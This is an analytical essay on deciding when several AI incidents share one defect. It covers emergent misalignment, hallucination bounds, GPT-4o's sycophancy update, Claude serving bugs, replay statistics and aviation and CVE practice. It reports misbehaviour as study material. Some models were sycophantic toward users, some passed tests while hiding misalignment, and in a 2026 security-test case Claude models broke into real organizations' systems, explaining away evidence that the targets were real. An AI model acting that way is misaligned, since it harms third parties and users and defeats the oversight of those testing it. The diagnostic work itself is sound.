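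That last result should worry anyone who groups failures by symptom, because both models were misaligned, yet a correction derived from one harmed the other.

Haseeb and Tahir disagree with Li and colleagues less than it appears, because all three of Haseeb and Tahir's training sets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions among models trained on advice. Wang and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues', because the same features reduced misalignment in both their code and advice models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and a different method, and either might explain the difference. For an Olmo model, it seems safer to treat bad advice and insecure code as two defects.

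The internal features may also be only one route to the failure. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers added a penalty during training to keep certain features from driving misalignment. After two training passes through bad financial advice, one model still gave misaligned answers about 32 percent of the time, apparently because the bad data had caused misalignment by another route. A feature can therefore control a failure without being its root cause.

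Similarly, retraining on good data can nearly eliminate a model's varied bad answers while leaving more of the original fault. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on correct answers for just 35 steps. Misalignment fell to 0.1 percent with secure code and 0.5 percent with correct health advice. But by the end of the experiment, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

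*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how much such quick recoveries mean. In its experiments, misaligned models also recovered after a few good examples, but the speed was largely due to a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The researchers found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), some treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context resembled the bad training data. A drop in failures on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't prove that the cause is gone.

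### Invented answers

The skeptic's other example of a defect that seemed to name only a symptom was "makes things up". Research from 2025 suggests that this is true of the category as a whole, but that some of the failures in it do come from an underlying defect.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answers a question. Some features that lead it to decline seem to be active by default for any user's question. When the model recognizes a name, "known entity" features suppress them and it answers. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

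The same mechanism can also misfire without researchers intervening. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It had evidently learned to recognize his name but not which papers he wrote. The known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer.

These interventions are good evidence that one fault can produce many different false answers, one for each half-familiar name. But the evidence covers only a handful of prompts. The researchers had to push the features well beyond their activity on the original prompts to get interesting effects, and some interventions did not work as expected. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. We can't infer from these results how many of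 a chatbot's invented citations come from the same fault.

Other false answers have a common origin but no local fault. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model would make some errors even if every statement in its training data were true. Their argument concerns *pretraining*, the main stage, in which a model learns to match the patterns of a huge body of text. It starts from a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. A language model can do this task if one treats any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability as valid. If it sorts statements badly, it must also generate false ones, at a rate that satisfies

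error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies at the threshold. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is small too. If a model cannot distinguish a stranger's real birthday from the other dates, the first term will be large and the model will invent birthdays.

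For arbitrary facts like this, they also prove a bound based on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and N is the number of examples. Suppose there are 100 million birthday examples and 20 percent of them are one-offs. The second term is about 0.5 percent and the third about 1.5 percent, so the model will get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong, minus δ.

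The failures share an explanation, but it applies to every model trained this way, so an investigator can't use it to find what is wrong with a particular version. An engineer couldn't find a faulty part in this model comparable to a badly assembled bearing, and adding a missing birthday to the training data would help only with that person's birthday.

Missing facts do not explain every false answer. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the open model DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three in ten separate attempts, though the correct answer is one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error to a poor model rather than missing facts. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training data or fail on questions unlike any they were trained on.

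An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false answers about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles. The statistical argument therefore fits an invented birthday but not the paper wrongly credited to Karpathy, which the misfiring recognition mechanism explains better. Both are confident falsehoods about a person, so an editor might easily call them variants, but they probably have different causes.

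Kalai and colleagues suggest that developers could correct how tests score "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave it no credit. On such a test a guess can only help, so developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess. They propose that tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If the instructions were to answer only when more than 90 percent confident, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would earn one. They support their argument with a proof about optimal guessing and the survey of tests. Confirming it would require training otherwise identical models under both scoring rules.

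They also argue that false answers are inevitable only in models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A system could avoid them by answering from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that, under idealized conditions, suitable training data and methods could make such errors negligibly rare.

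### One update and many conversations

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them talked to the updated model, but the update must have affected a very large number of conversations.

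OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. As with the A320's flight control software, engineers could restore the old version without knowing exactly what was wrong with the new one. Comparing the two versions gives good evidence that the update caused the problem, but the comparison is less controlled than a laboratory experiment because OpenAI had also changed the prompt a day earlier.

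It also doesn't identify which part of the update was at fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is plausible, since people often like being agreed with, but testing it would mean retraining the model with each change left out in turn.

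If the assessment is right, no single change was defective. FAA engineers look for a similar pattern when they track events that happen only if two particular parts both fail. An investigator could reasonably group all the sycophantic conversations under the update, because withdrawing it would stop them, but a developer who wanted to keep the update's improvements would need a narrower diagnosis.

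### One complaint and several faults

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers in August 2025. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had found and fixed two unrelated bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025). It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, which it had not listed as affected by either bug. A third bug turned out to have corrupted that model's output (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

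In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had got worse, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again gives three separate causes.

| Episode | Fault | Models affected | Began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Error in routing requests to servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 |
| 2025 | Misconfigured servers that corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 |
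| 2025 | Compiler bug that affected the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3 | August 26 |
| 2026 | Lower default setting for reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 |
| 2026 | Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 |
| 2026 | Instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | April 16 |

None of the six faults was in the model's weights, so a tester could have run an exact copy of the weights for weeks without seeing any of these failures. The three faults from 2025 were in the software and servers that run the model, which an investigator has to consider along with the prompt, tools and filters.

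In both episodes, each fault affected different requests over a different period. The three faults from 2025 overlapped, and Anthropic wrote, "Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates." The routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31, 2025. Anyone watching the number of complaints would have seen a single rise and might have stopped investigating after finding the first bug.

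The bug that discarded reasoning also shows the opposite problem, that one defect can produce complaints that seem unrelated. The system was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it then kept clearing reasoning at every turn. Some users found the model forgetful and repetitive. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which sounds like a billing error. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the missing text prevented the system from reusing stored work.

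Anthropic narrowed the search in 2026 by comparing deployments. Customers who used the models directly through its API were unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in the products built around the models. Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and testing the effect of each. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although weeks of earlier testing had found nothing. Because this method changed the prompt directly, it gives stronger evidence of the cause than the timing of the complaints. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the reasoning bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally.

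### Tracing failures back to training

If the fault comes from training, developers need a way to find which part of training caused it. OpenAI did this for a mostly harmless habit, ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin". That use rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The habit was worse in later models.

The first clue was that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in its optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, but it could not directly account for all the mentions, because a third of them came from conversations without it.

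OpenAI then compared pairs of answers to the same training task, one that mentioned a goblin or gremlin and one that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answer with the creature higher. As training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the model had learned the habit in one setting and carried it into others.

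This chain of correlations is convincing, but it is not a retraining experiment. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but possibly only because users could no longer select the prompt that brought out the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many examples with the creatures. A defect can evidently outlast the model version where people first notice it, so the fleet may include several sets of weights.

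Developers can also check training data for problems before anyone complains. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of a training set was bad, even though the model still passed their misalignment test. The feature was also among the 100 whose activity rose most when they measured it on the training data alone, without using any test questions. But they already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for, which an investigator facing a new type of incident would not know. Data attribution is a more direct approach that estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies it to emergent misalignment.

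Software can cluster incident reports by how similar their wording is, but that mostly groups similar symptoms. It would probably put many of the 2025 complaints about Claude in one cluster, even though three different bugs caused them, and separate the bank robbery from the hangover cure. Li and colleagues instead measure the distance between prompts using the model's own activations, which may be closer to what an investigator needs. But simple distance failed to predict how misalignment changed when they paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens. A more complex measure did better, but they had to fit it to scored answers from the misaligned model, and it works only if the investigator already suspects a particular set of training data.

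## How to decide whether several AI incidents share one defect

The skeptic's objection to grouping AI incidents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Incidents belong together only if one fixed fault produced them.
2. A learned system's failures vary with its inputs.
3. Therefore nobody can group a learned system's incidents by defect.

### Where the objection goes wrong

The skeptic's conclusion follows only if failures that vary with inputs never come from a fixed fault. The Boeing 737's displays, which went blank only for seven runways, are a counterexample from conventional software, and the model that OpenAI's researchers trained on bad car advice is a counterexample from machine learning.

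Grouping incidents under one defect only requires that one change would have prevented them all. A model's weights and configuration stay the same between updates, so a developer can at least look for such a change. Premise 1 is right that something has to stay the same, because otherwise a developer would have nothing to correct, but it is too strict if "fault" means a part that an engineer can point to. Nobody has said publicly which lines of the A320's L104 software were wrong, yet the authorities could treat every computer running it as one group, because an earlier version lacked the problem.

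Premise 2 is true, and it causes more trouble with models than with aircraft. A 737 with the faulty software lost its screens whenever the crew selected one of the seven runways, whereas a model may fail in three replies out of a hundred to the same message. A model defect therefore usually makes failure more likely over a range of inputs, and the effect can weaken gradually toward the edge of that range, as it did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Investigators have to compare failure rates, and they won't be able to tell with confidence whether some incidents near the edge come from the defect.

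The skeptic can still fairly ask how large the change may be. Adding a missing birthday to the training data corrects only one invented birthday, while training the model to say "I don't know" more often might correct them all. But switching the model off would also prevent every incident, so if any change counts, all incidents belong to the same group. Software engineers have the same problem, and they require the change to be minimal.

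### Counting software defects by their fixes

The CVE Program, which runs the public list of known software vulnerabilities, needs a rule for what counts as one vulnerability. Its 2016 draft (CVE Program, 2016) proposed that it stop counting by type and instead ask whether each vulnerability could be fixed independently. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, use that criterion.

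Under these rules, two vulnerabilities should get separate numbers if each has its own fix. If a program writes past the end of its memory only when a number has already overflowed, the overflow and the write count as one vulnerability. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share a number.

The rules also set defaults for uncertain cases. An organization that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one number, but if it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should assign separate numbers. These defaults suit a catalog, which has to give every entry a number. An investigator of AI incidents can also leave an incident unassigned, and should probably do so often.

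The best evidence for grouping failures by the fix that stops them comes from fuzzing, in which software feeds a program many altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. For *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), researchers collected 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small tool for programmers. They compiled 812 later versions of the program, ran every input on each version, and noted which change stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped the crashes from all but about a hundred of the inputs.

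The researchers then grouped the same crashes by symptom, using the last three functions running when the program failed. This produced 595 groups for nine bugs, with one bug spread over 362 of them. Yet about 16 percent of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug, which only two inputs had triggered, had no group of its own, so keeping one crash per group could have missed it. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) describes two crash reports that shared the same error and 27 consecutive function calls but belonged to different issues.

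Sorting by fix worked for cxxfilt partly because the researchers checked that each fix was really only one. They split one update, which had imported a batch of changes, into five. They didn't assign four inputs to any bug because they couldn't see why the change had stopped the crash. An AI developer needs the same caution with new model versions, since each one contains a huge number of changes. Grouping incidents just because they stopped after the same update would put unrelated failures together.

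*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar rule, under which a developer could treat a failure as new if the mitigations for earlier failures would not address it.

The rule can also go wrong. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes an automatic repair system that tests each new crash against its existing patches and discards the crash as a duplicate if a patch stops it. In a competition, one of its patches fixed three bugs that the organizers had counted separately. The program being repaired had made the same mistake in its checks for the words "true", "false" and "null". A programmer could have corrected each check separately, so the CVE criterion would favor three entries, but the system treated them as one. Its developers call the question "extremely subjective".

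Another patch caught the error message and returned an empty result, which stopped the crash but left the fault in place. The developers found an incorrect patch of this general kind for 1 of 33 bugs that the organizers had planted, but for 10 of 14 other bugs, which lacked good tests of normal behavior. The AI equivalent is a filter that blocks every reply containing a dose. It would stop every dangerous-dose incident, whatever its cause, but it would also block all the correct doses. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of bug-finding by AI, avoids this problem by requiring that one fix resolve both reports because they describe the same flaw, not merely because they are related or close together.

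### Five tests of sameness

An investigator often can't try a fix at first and has to rely on some other sign that incidents belong together. Each of these five tests gets some cases right and others wrong:

| Test | A case it gets right | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same version | GPT-4o's sycophantic replies in April 2025 arrived with one update and stopped when OpenAI withdrew it | Complaints about Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 concerned one version but came from three bugs outside the weights |
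| Same trigger | Selecting any of seven runways exposed one error in the 737's displays | Leaving a 787's power on too long exposed separate faults in three systems |
| Same internal mechanism | Half-recognized names led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer when it should have declined | Several features contributed to GPT-4o's misalignment, although one set of training examples had caused it |
| Same training cause | Bad car advice led to answers about bank robbery and a hangover cure | Invented birthdays all come from pretraining, but so do the correct ones |
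| Same fix | One correction stopped 31,103 crashes of cxxfilt that looked like hundreds of problems | One error handler can hide unrelated faults without correcting any |

The tests also differ in who can use them. Anyone with good records can compare versions and triggers. Looking for a mechanism requires access to the weights, and usually a research team. Normally only the developer can retrain the model, but an operator can try many fixes without the developer's help because it controls the system prompt, tools and filters.

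It seems best to judge whether incidents share a defect by whether one fix stops them all, and to use the other tests to suggest what to try. Even plain similarity can help with that. Users of *Taxi* (2026), a system that clusters the steps of AI agents, noticed a group of nearly identical login failures in otherwise unrelated runs. Somebody had revoked a credential that all the runs used. In another cluster, agents kept reporting that a search had found nothing. They correctly reported what the search tool had returned, but the tool was silently failing on certain patterns.

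When software groups a large collection of incidents by similarity, it may put A, B and C together because A resembles B and B resembles C, even though A and C have nothing in common. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which compares the explanations, triggers and corrections of agent failures, therefore also checks how similar each group is overall and splits any group whose members are not similar enough.

### A replay procedure

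Once investigators have a suspected group, they can test it in five steps:

1. Merge reports of the same occurrence. Conversation identifiers and times usually settle this. Similar wording doesn't, because two customers can have the same complaint.
2. Replay each occurrence many times without changing anything. Use the same weights, configuration, conversation and tool results, and record how often the failure returns.
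3. Change one factor, such as an instruction, a tool or a sampling setting, and replay the occurrence as many times again.
4. Compare the two failure rates, and repeat any promising result with new replays.
5. Assign the occurrence to a defect if a small change stops the failure and ordinary requests still work. Otherwise leave it unassigned.

Steps 2 to 4 are necessary even after a close reading of the records. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that a label based on a finished transcript can't establish whether an event caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. For example, an agent might misread a file early on and delete the wrong folder an hour later. Even if the misreading looks like the cause, the agent might have deleted the folder anyway. To find out, somebody has to correct the misreading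 and let the agent continue from there.

Restored copies of an agent's run can agree with one another and still fail to reproduce the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script instead of a model. With a 5 percent tool failure rate, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and with a 20 percent rate, in 20 of them. Yet the five copies of each state agreed perfectly with one another. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. After the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

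Investigators also need to control for the effects of restoring and editing. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier method that restores an agent, changes an action, and compares the result with a placebo in which the restored agent repeats its original action. For a chatbot, investigators who test the effect of deleting an instruction could, as a placebo, replace it with a harmless one of the same length.

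### Why one rerun proves nothing

Suppose a conversation produces a harmful answer 20 percent of the time. An engineer deletes a suspicious instruction, reruns the conversation once and gets a harmless answer. The rerun had an 80 percent chance of producing a harmless answer even if the instruction had nothing to do with the problem.

If the original failure rate is p and the change does nothing, the chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the engineer needs this many reruns without a failure:

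| Original failure rate | Good reruns needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |

One bad answer after the change also proves little, because the failure rate may have dropped from 60 percent to 5. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well models find bugs in conventional programs, counts a crash only if it happens in all three runs. That rule is reasonable for most crashes, but a model failure that occurs 30 percent of the time would meet it less than 3 percent of the time.

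The original rate is an estimate, so it is better to compare two samples. Suppose the harmful answer appears in 30 of 100 replays with the instruction and 2 of 100 without it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 37, and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same idea to single steps in an agent's run. It makes the agent redo one step and continue from there, then measures how the distribution of final outcomes shifts, but its developer has validated it only on artificial examples.

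Testing many changes also makes it more likely that a useless one will look effective by luck. An investigator who tries six changes on each of 16 occurrences makes 96 comparisons. If every change is useless but has a 5 percent chance of looking effective in each comparison, about five comparisons will be false positives. This is why step 4 includes new replays. Trying the change on occurrences that weren't used to choose it is an even better check.

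### An invented example

An online pharmacy has a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. In one month, the pharmacy receives 24 reports of dangerous answers. Six are duplicates, mostly because a customer complained and a pharmacist then reported the same conversation, which leaves 18 occurrences. Ten involve a wrong dose and eight a missing warning, so a manager who grouped them by symptom would open two cases.

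The pharmacy's engineers replay each conversation 100 times. Two never fail, even in another 100 replays, so the engineers set them aside because they have no failure to test a change on. They test changes on four of the other 16 and find that the failures nearly vanish when they delete an instruction to answer in no more than 40 words. The failures stay rare when they put a harmless instruction in its place. Then they delete the original instruction in the remaining 12 conversations, and seven more stop failing.

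| Occurrences | Failure rate, unchanged | Instruction removed | Lookup tool corrected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 18–46% | 0–2% | No clear change | Defect A |
| 5 | 35–60% | No clear change | 0–1% | Defect B |
| 2 | 0 of 200 replays each | Not tested | Not tested | Unassigned |

Defect A caused seven missing warnings and four wrong doses. The model kept its answers short by leaving out the warnings, or by giving the adult dose without the child's. Defect B is in the medicine lookup tool, which returns the adult entry when the patient's age is blank. It caused five incidents, all wrong doses, and in the complaints they look just like the four wrong doses from defect A.

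If the engineers had stopped after deleting the instruction, complaints would have dropped by more than half and the pharmacy might have declared the problem solved, even though customers would have kept getting adult doses for their children.

The best evidence that the failures share one defect is that a change chosen to fix four conversations also fixed seven others that were not used in the search. If each failure had its own cause, there would be no reason to expect this.

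Two occurrences remain unassigned. The failure may be too rare to have appeared in the replays, since the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent after 200 good ones. Or perhaps the customer had uploaded a photograph that the pharmacy no longer has. Adding both to defect A because most of the others belong there would only be a guess. If the pharmacy leaves them open, the engineers can compare them with any similar case that later arrives with its photograph.

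Deleting the instruction also doesn't show where defect A is. The instruction may be unreasonable for medical questions, or the model may be unusually bad at deciding what to cut. Running the same instruction on another model version would help show which. If only one version drops the warnings, the defect is in the combination of that version and the instruction, and other companies that use that version with a length limit should hear about it.

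Suppose either correction alone stops the failure in a nineteenth conversation. The tool returned the adult entry, labeled as such, and the length limit led the model to drop the label. This failure has two root causes, so the engineers should list it under both defects but count it once. The defects stay separate because each also causes failures without the other.

### The 2026 security-test incidents

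The same questions arose in a real case. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a long assessment of the models' behavior. In the tests, a model has to find hidden text on a practice computer. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open.

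Even the number of occurrences depends on whether one counts incidents or runs. There were four incidents but seven runs, because one incident consisted of four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The runs involved four models: Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6, and an internal research model.

Grouping the incidents by fix gives one problem instead of the four that grouping by model version would give, because Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as intended. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traced all four to "the same root cause", the misconfiguration. This is correct, but the misconfiguration may not be the only root cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which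 Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so there was no misconfiguration to correct.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their output. It now judged two behaviors misaligned: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Much of the new evidence came from replaying the transcripts with one thing changed.

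| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the systems were real | Said they might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went outside the test about 45% of the time either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a system was on the public internet | Never continued by its original route, though it looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Engaged with its system in 67% of replays, against 69% before |
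| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly without changing anything |
| Research model | The company's name replaced with a fictional one | Stopped in none of the replays, against 5.5% before |
| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the situation was real | Stopped in all of the replays |

A single run can be misleading. In the original incident, the research model recognized the name of a real company and broke off the attack, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The original transcript alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the model stops once it knows a target is real. When Anthropic inserted a neutral sentence into the model's reasoning as a control, the model stopped 14 percent of the time. The result for the sentence about reality should be compared with that 14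 percent, and the effect is still very large.

These results give some reason to treat the behavior as more than one defect. Mythos 5 and the research model mostly described their surroundings as fake. Opus 4.7 identified the company it had found as real and acted on the assumption that it had permission. Training a model to recognize real systems might help the research model but would not help Opus 4.7.

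There is also some reason to keep the incidents grouped together. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays if it was the latest message, but in only 40 percent if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model, and suspects that all three tended to continue a course of action because they had already started it. A direct prohibition stopped both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but this is weaker evidence of a shared defect, since forbidding an action may prevent it whatever the reason for it, just as switching off a 787 every three weeks can prevent a fault without showing what causes it.

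Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. It also compared two versions of Mythos 5 trained onward from the same point. On a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more exercises in respecting boundaries scored 2.8 and the released version scored 4.1. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave earlier exercises of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, and that the omission probably contributed to the model's behavior. The comparison used simulated scenarios and provides little evidence about the other three models.

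On this evidence, all seven runs belong under the misconfiguration. Mythos 5 and the research model can provisionally share a second group for explaining away evidence. Opus 4.7's assumption of permission should have its own entry, linked to that group. The early Opus 4.6 should not be assigned to a behavioral group, because Anthropic had not yet run these experiments on it.

The Opus 4.6 incident also suggests a cause that the phrase "the misconfiguration" obscures. The model had accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's software. The model tried to quit seven more times. The research model had also lost its target. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a working way to quit, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. A reliable way to quit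 might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents, even with the internet connection open.

Anthropic's replays are limited because they start partway through a run, after the model has begun to misbehave, and because another model simulated many of the responses and graded the results. METR, an independent evaluation group, has an agreement to investigate the incidents with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

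### Lumping, splitting and who gains

Grouping incidents that have different causes hides the smaller defect. Once the pharmacy deletes its instruction and closes the case, nobody looks for the faulty lookup tool. Investigators can also miss a pattern by treating incidents with the same cause separately, as happened with the 737 rudder, where each crash was unexplained on its own.

A team deciding whether to investigate should group incidents loosely, because a mistaken group wastes only some engineers' time, while a missed one may let the harm continue. Before closing a case, the team should group strictly, counting only the incidents that no longer occur when replayed with the correction.

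Developers can gain from either error. A developer that lumps incidents together can announce one fix for many of them, and its own model looks better if the shared cause is a partner's mistake. Anthropic's July account tended in that direction, though the company replaced it six weeks later. Lumping can also shorten testing. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues lets a developer stop once the probability of meeting a new kind of failure is low enough. A developer that defines each kind of failure very broadly will see fewer new kinds and reach that point sooner.

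A developer that splits incidents across separate defects can describe each incident as isolated, and may keep every group too small to trigger a reporting duty. Splitting also improves the apparent results of anyone judged by the number of defects found or fixed. *PatchIsland* warns that the usual measure of repair systems, the number of plausible patches, is easy to inflate because a single vulnerability can count as several.

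The CVE Program has a similar conflict of interest, because the supplier of a product usually gets the first chance to number its vulnerabilities. If a vulnerability is already public, the supplier has 72 hours to do so. If it refuses or doesn't answer, a body above it decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, has somebody else assign the number. Anyone may dispute a decision. Organizations may merge or split entries as they learn more, but they must explain why they withdraw a published one.

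An AI incident database or regulator could adopt most of this. It would let the developer propose a grouping, since the developer can run the replays. The developer would have to report the change that stopped the failures in each group, the failure rates before and after that change, and the number of incidents left unassigned. The database or regulator would keep the individual incident records so that an outsider who doubted the grouping could regroup them.

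## Finding the affected models and estimating the risk of one defect

Once investigators know that several occurrences share a defect, they must find everything else that has it and estimate how much harm it will do if uncorrected. For airliners, the FAA does both with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Before the agency introduced it in 2011, its engineers relied mostly on their own judgment for everything except engines.

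The FAA published a revised handbook for public comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement parts. The accompanying policy statement, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, would cancel the 2011 version. The new statement still had "DRAFT" in place of a date in late 2025, and the FAA does not seem to have issued a final version since, so the draft's rules and guideline values could still change.

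### How the FAA finds the affected airplanes

The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* defines a fleet as every airplane on which the condition could occur, as long as the airplanes are similar enough to analyze together. For a common design problem, engineers count all airplanes of substantially similar design, including those that another company has modified. For a bad batch of parts, they count only the airplanes known or estimated to have one of those parts, often identified by a range of serial numbers. If several models have the same problem, all of them belong to the fleet.

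When engineers know that only some airplanes have the bad part but not which ones, they multiply the risk by the likelihood that any given airplane is affected, according to the FAA order on safety data. If a tenth of the airplanes have the part, they multiply by 0.1.

The FAA splits a fleet into sub-fleets when the risk differs between them, for example because freighters fly fewer hours than passenger versions. Engineers calculate each sub-fleet's risk separately and usually add the results, and they can justify a different deadline for each sub-fleet. For the risk to an individual passenger, they use the riskiest sub-fleet's figure instead of an average, because a low average would not protect the people flying on the riskiest airplanes.

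Engineers also count airplanes that nobody has built yet, unless the manufacturer plans to change production.

### Which models to check

An AI developer should start from the place where the defect is. For the invented pharmacy's faulty lookup tool, the fleet is every product that uses the tool, whichever model it runs on. If the defect is in a model's weights, the search is wider:

| Possibly affected | Why it might have the defect | What to check |
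|---|---|---|
| Other products on the same version | They run the same weights | Whether the failure returns with each product's own prompt, tools and filters |
| Earlier and later versions | They may share training data or rewards | When the failure first appears |
| Fine-tuned models | Their training started from the defective weights | Whether the extra training removed the defect or only hid it |
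| Distilled models | They learned from the defective model's outputs | Which model produced their training data |
| Other developers' models | They may share a base model or training data | Whether the same correction works |

An airworthiness directive covers a modified airplane unless the owner shows that the modification removed the danger. It seems sensible to treat fine-tuned models the same way and presume that they have the original model's defect unless someone shows otherwise. A few replays of the incident without a failure would not be enough, because a model treated for a defect can pass standard tests and still have it.

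The rule about airplanes not yet built also applies to AI models. A developer that counted only the versions already in service would have left out GPT-5.5, which inherited its predecessors' tendency to mention goblins.

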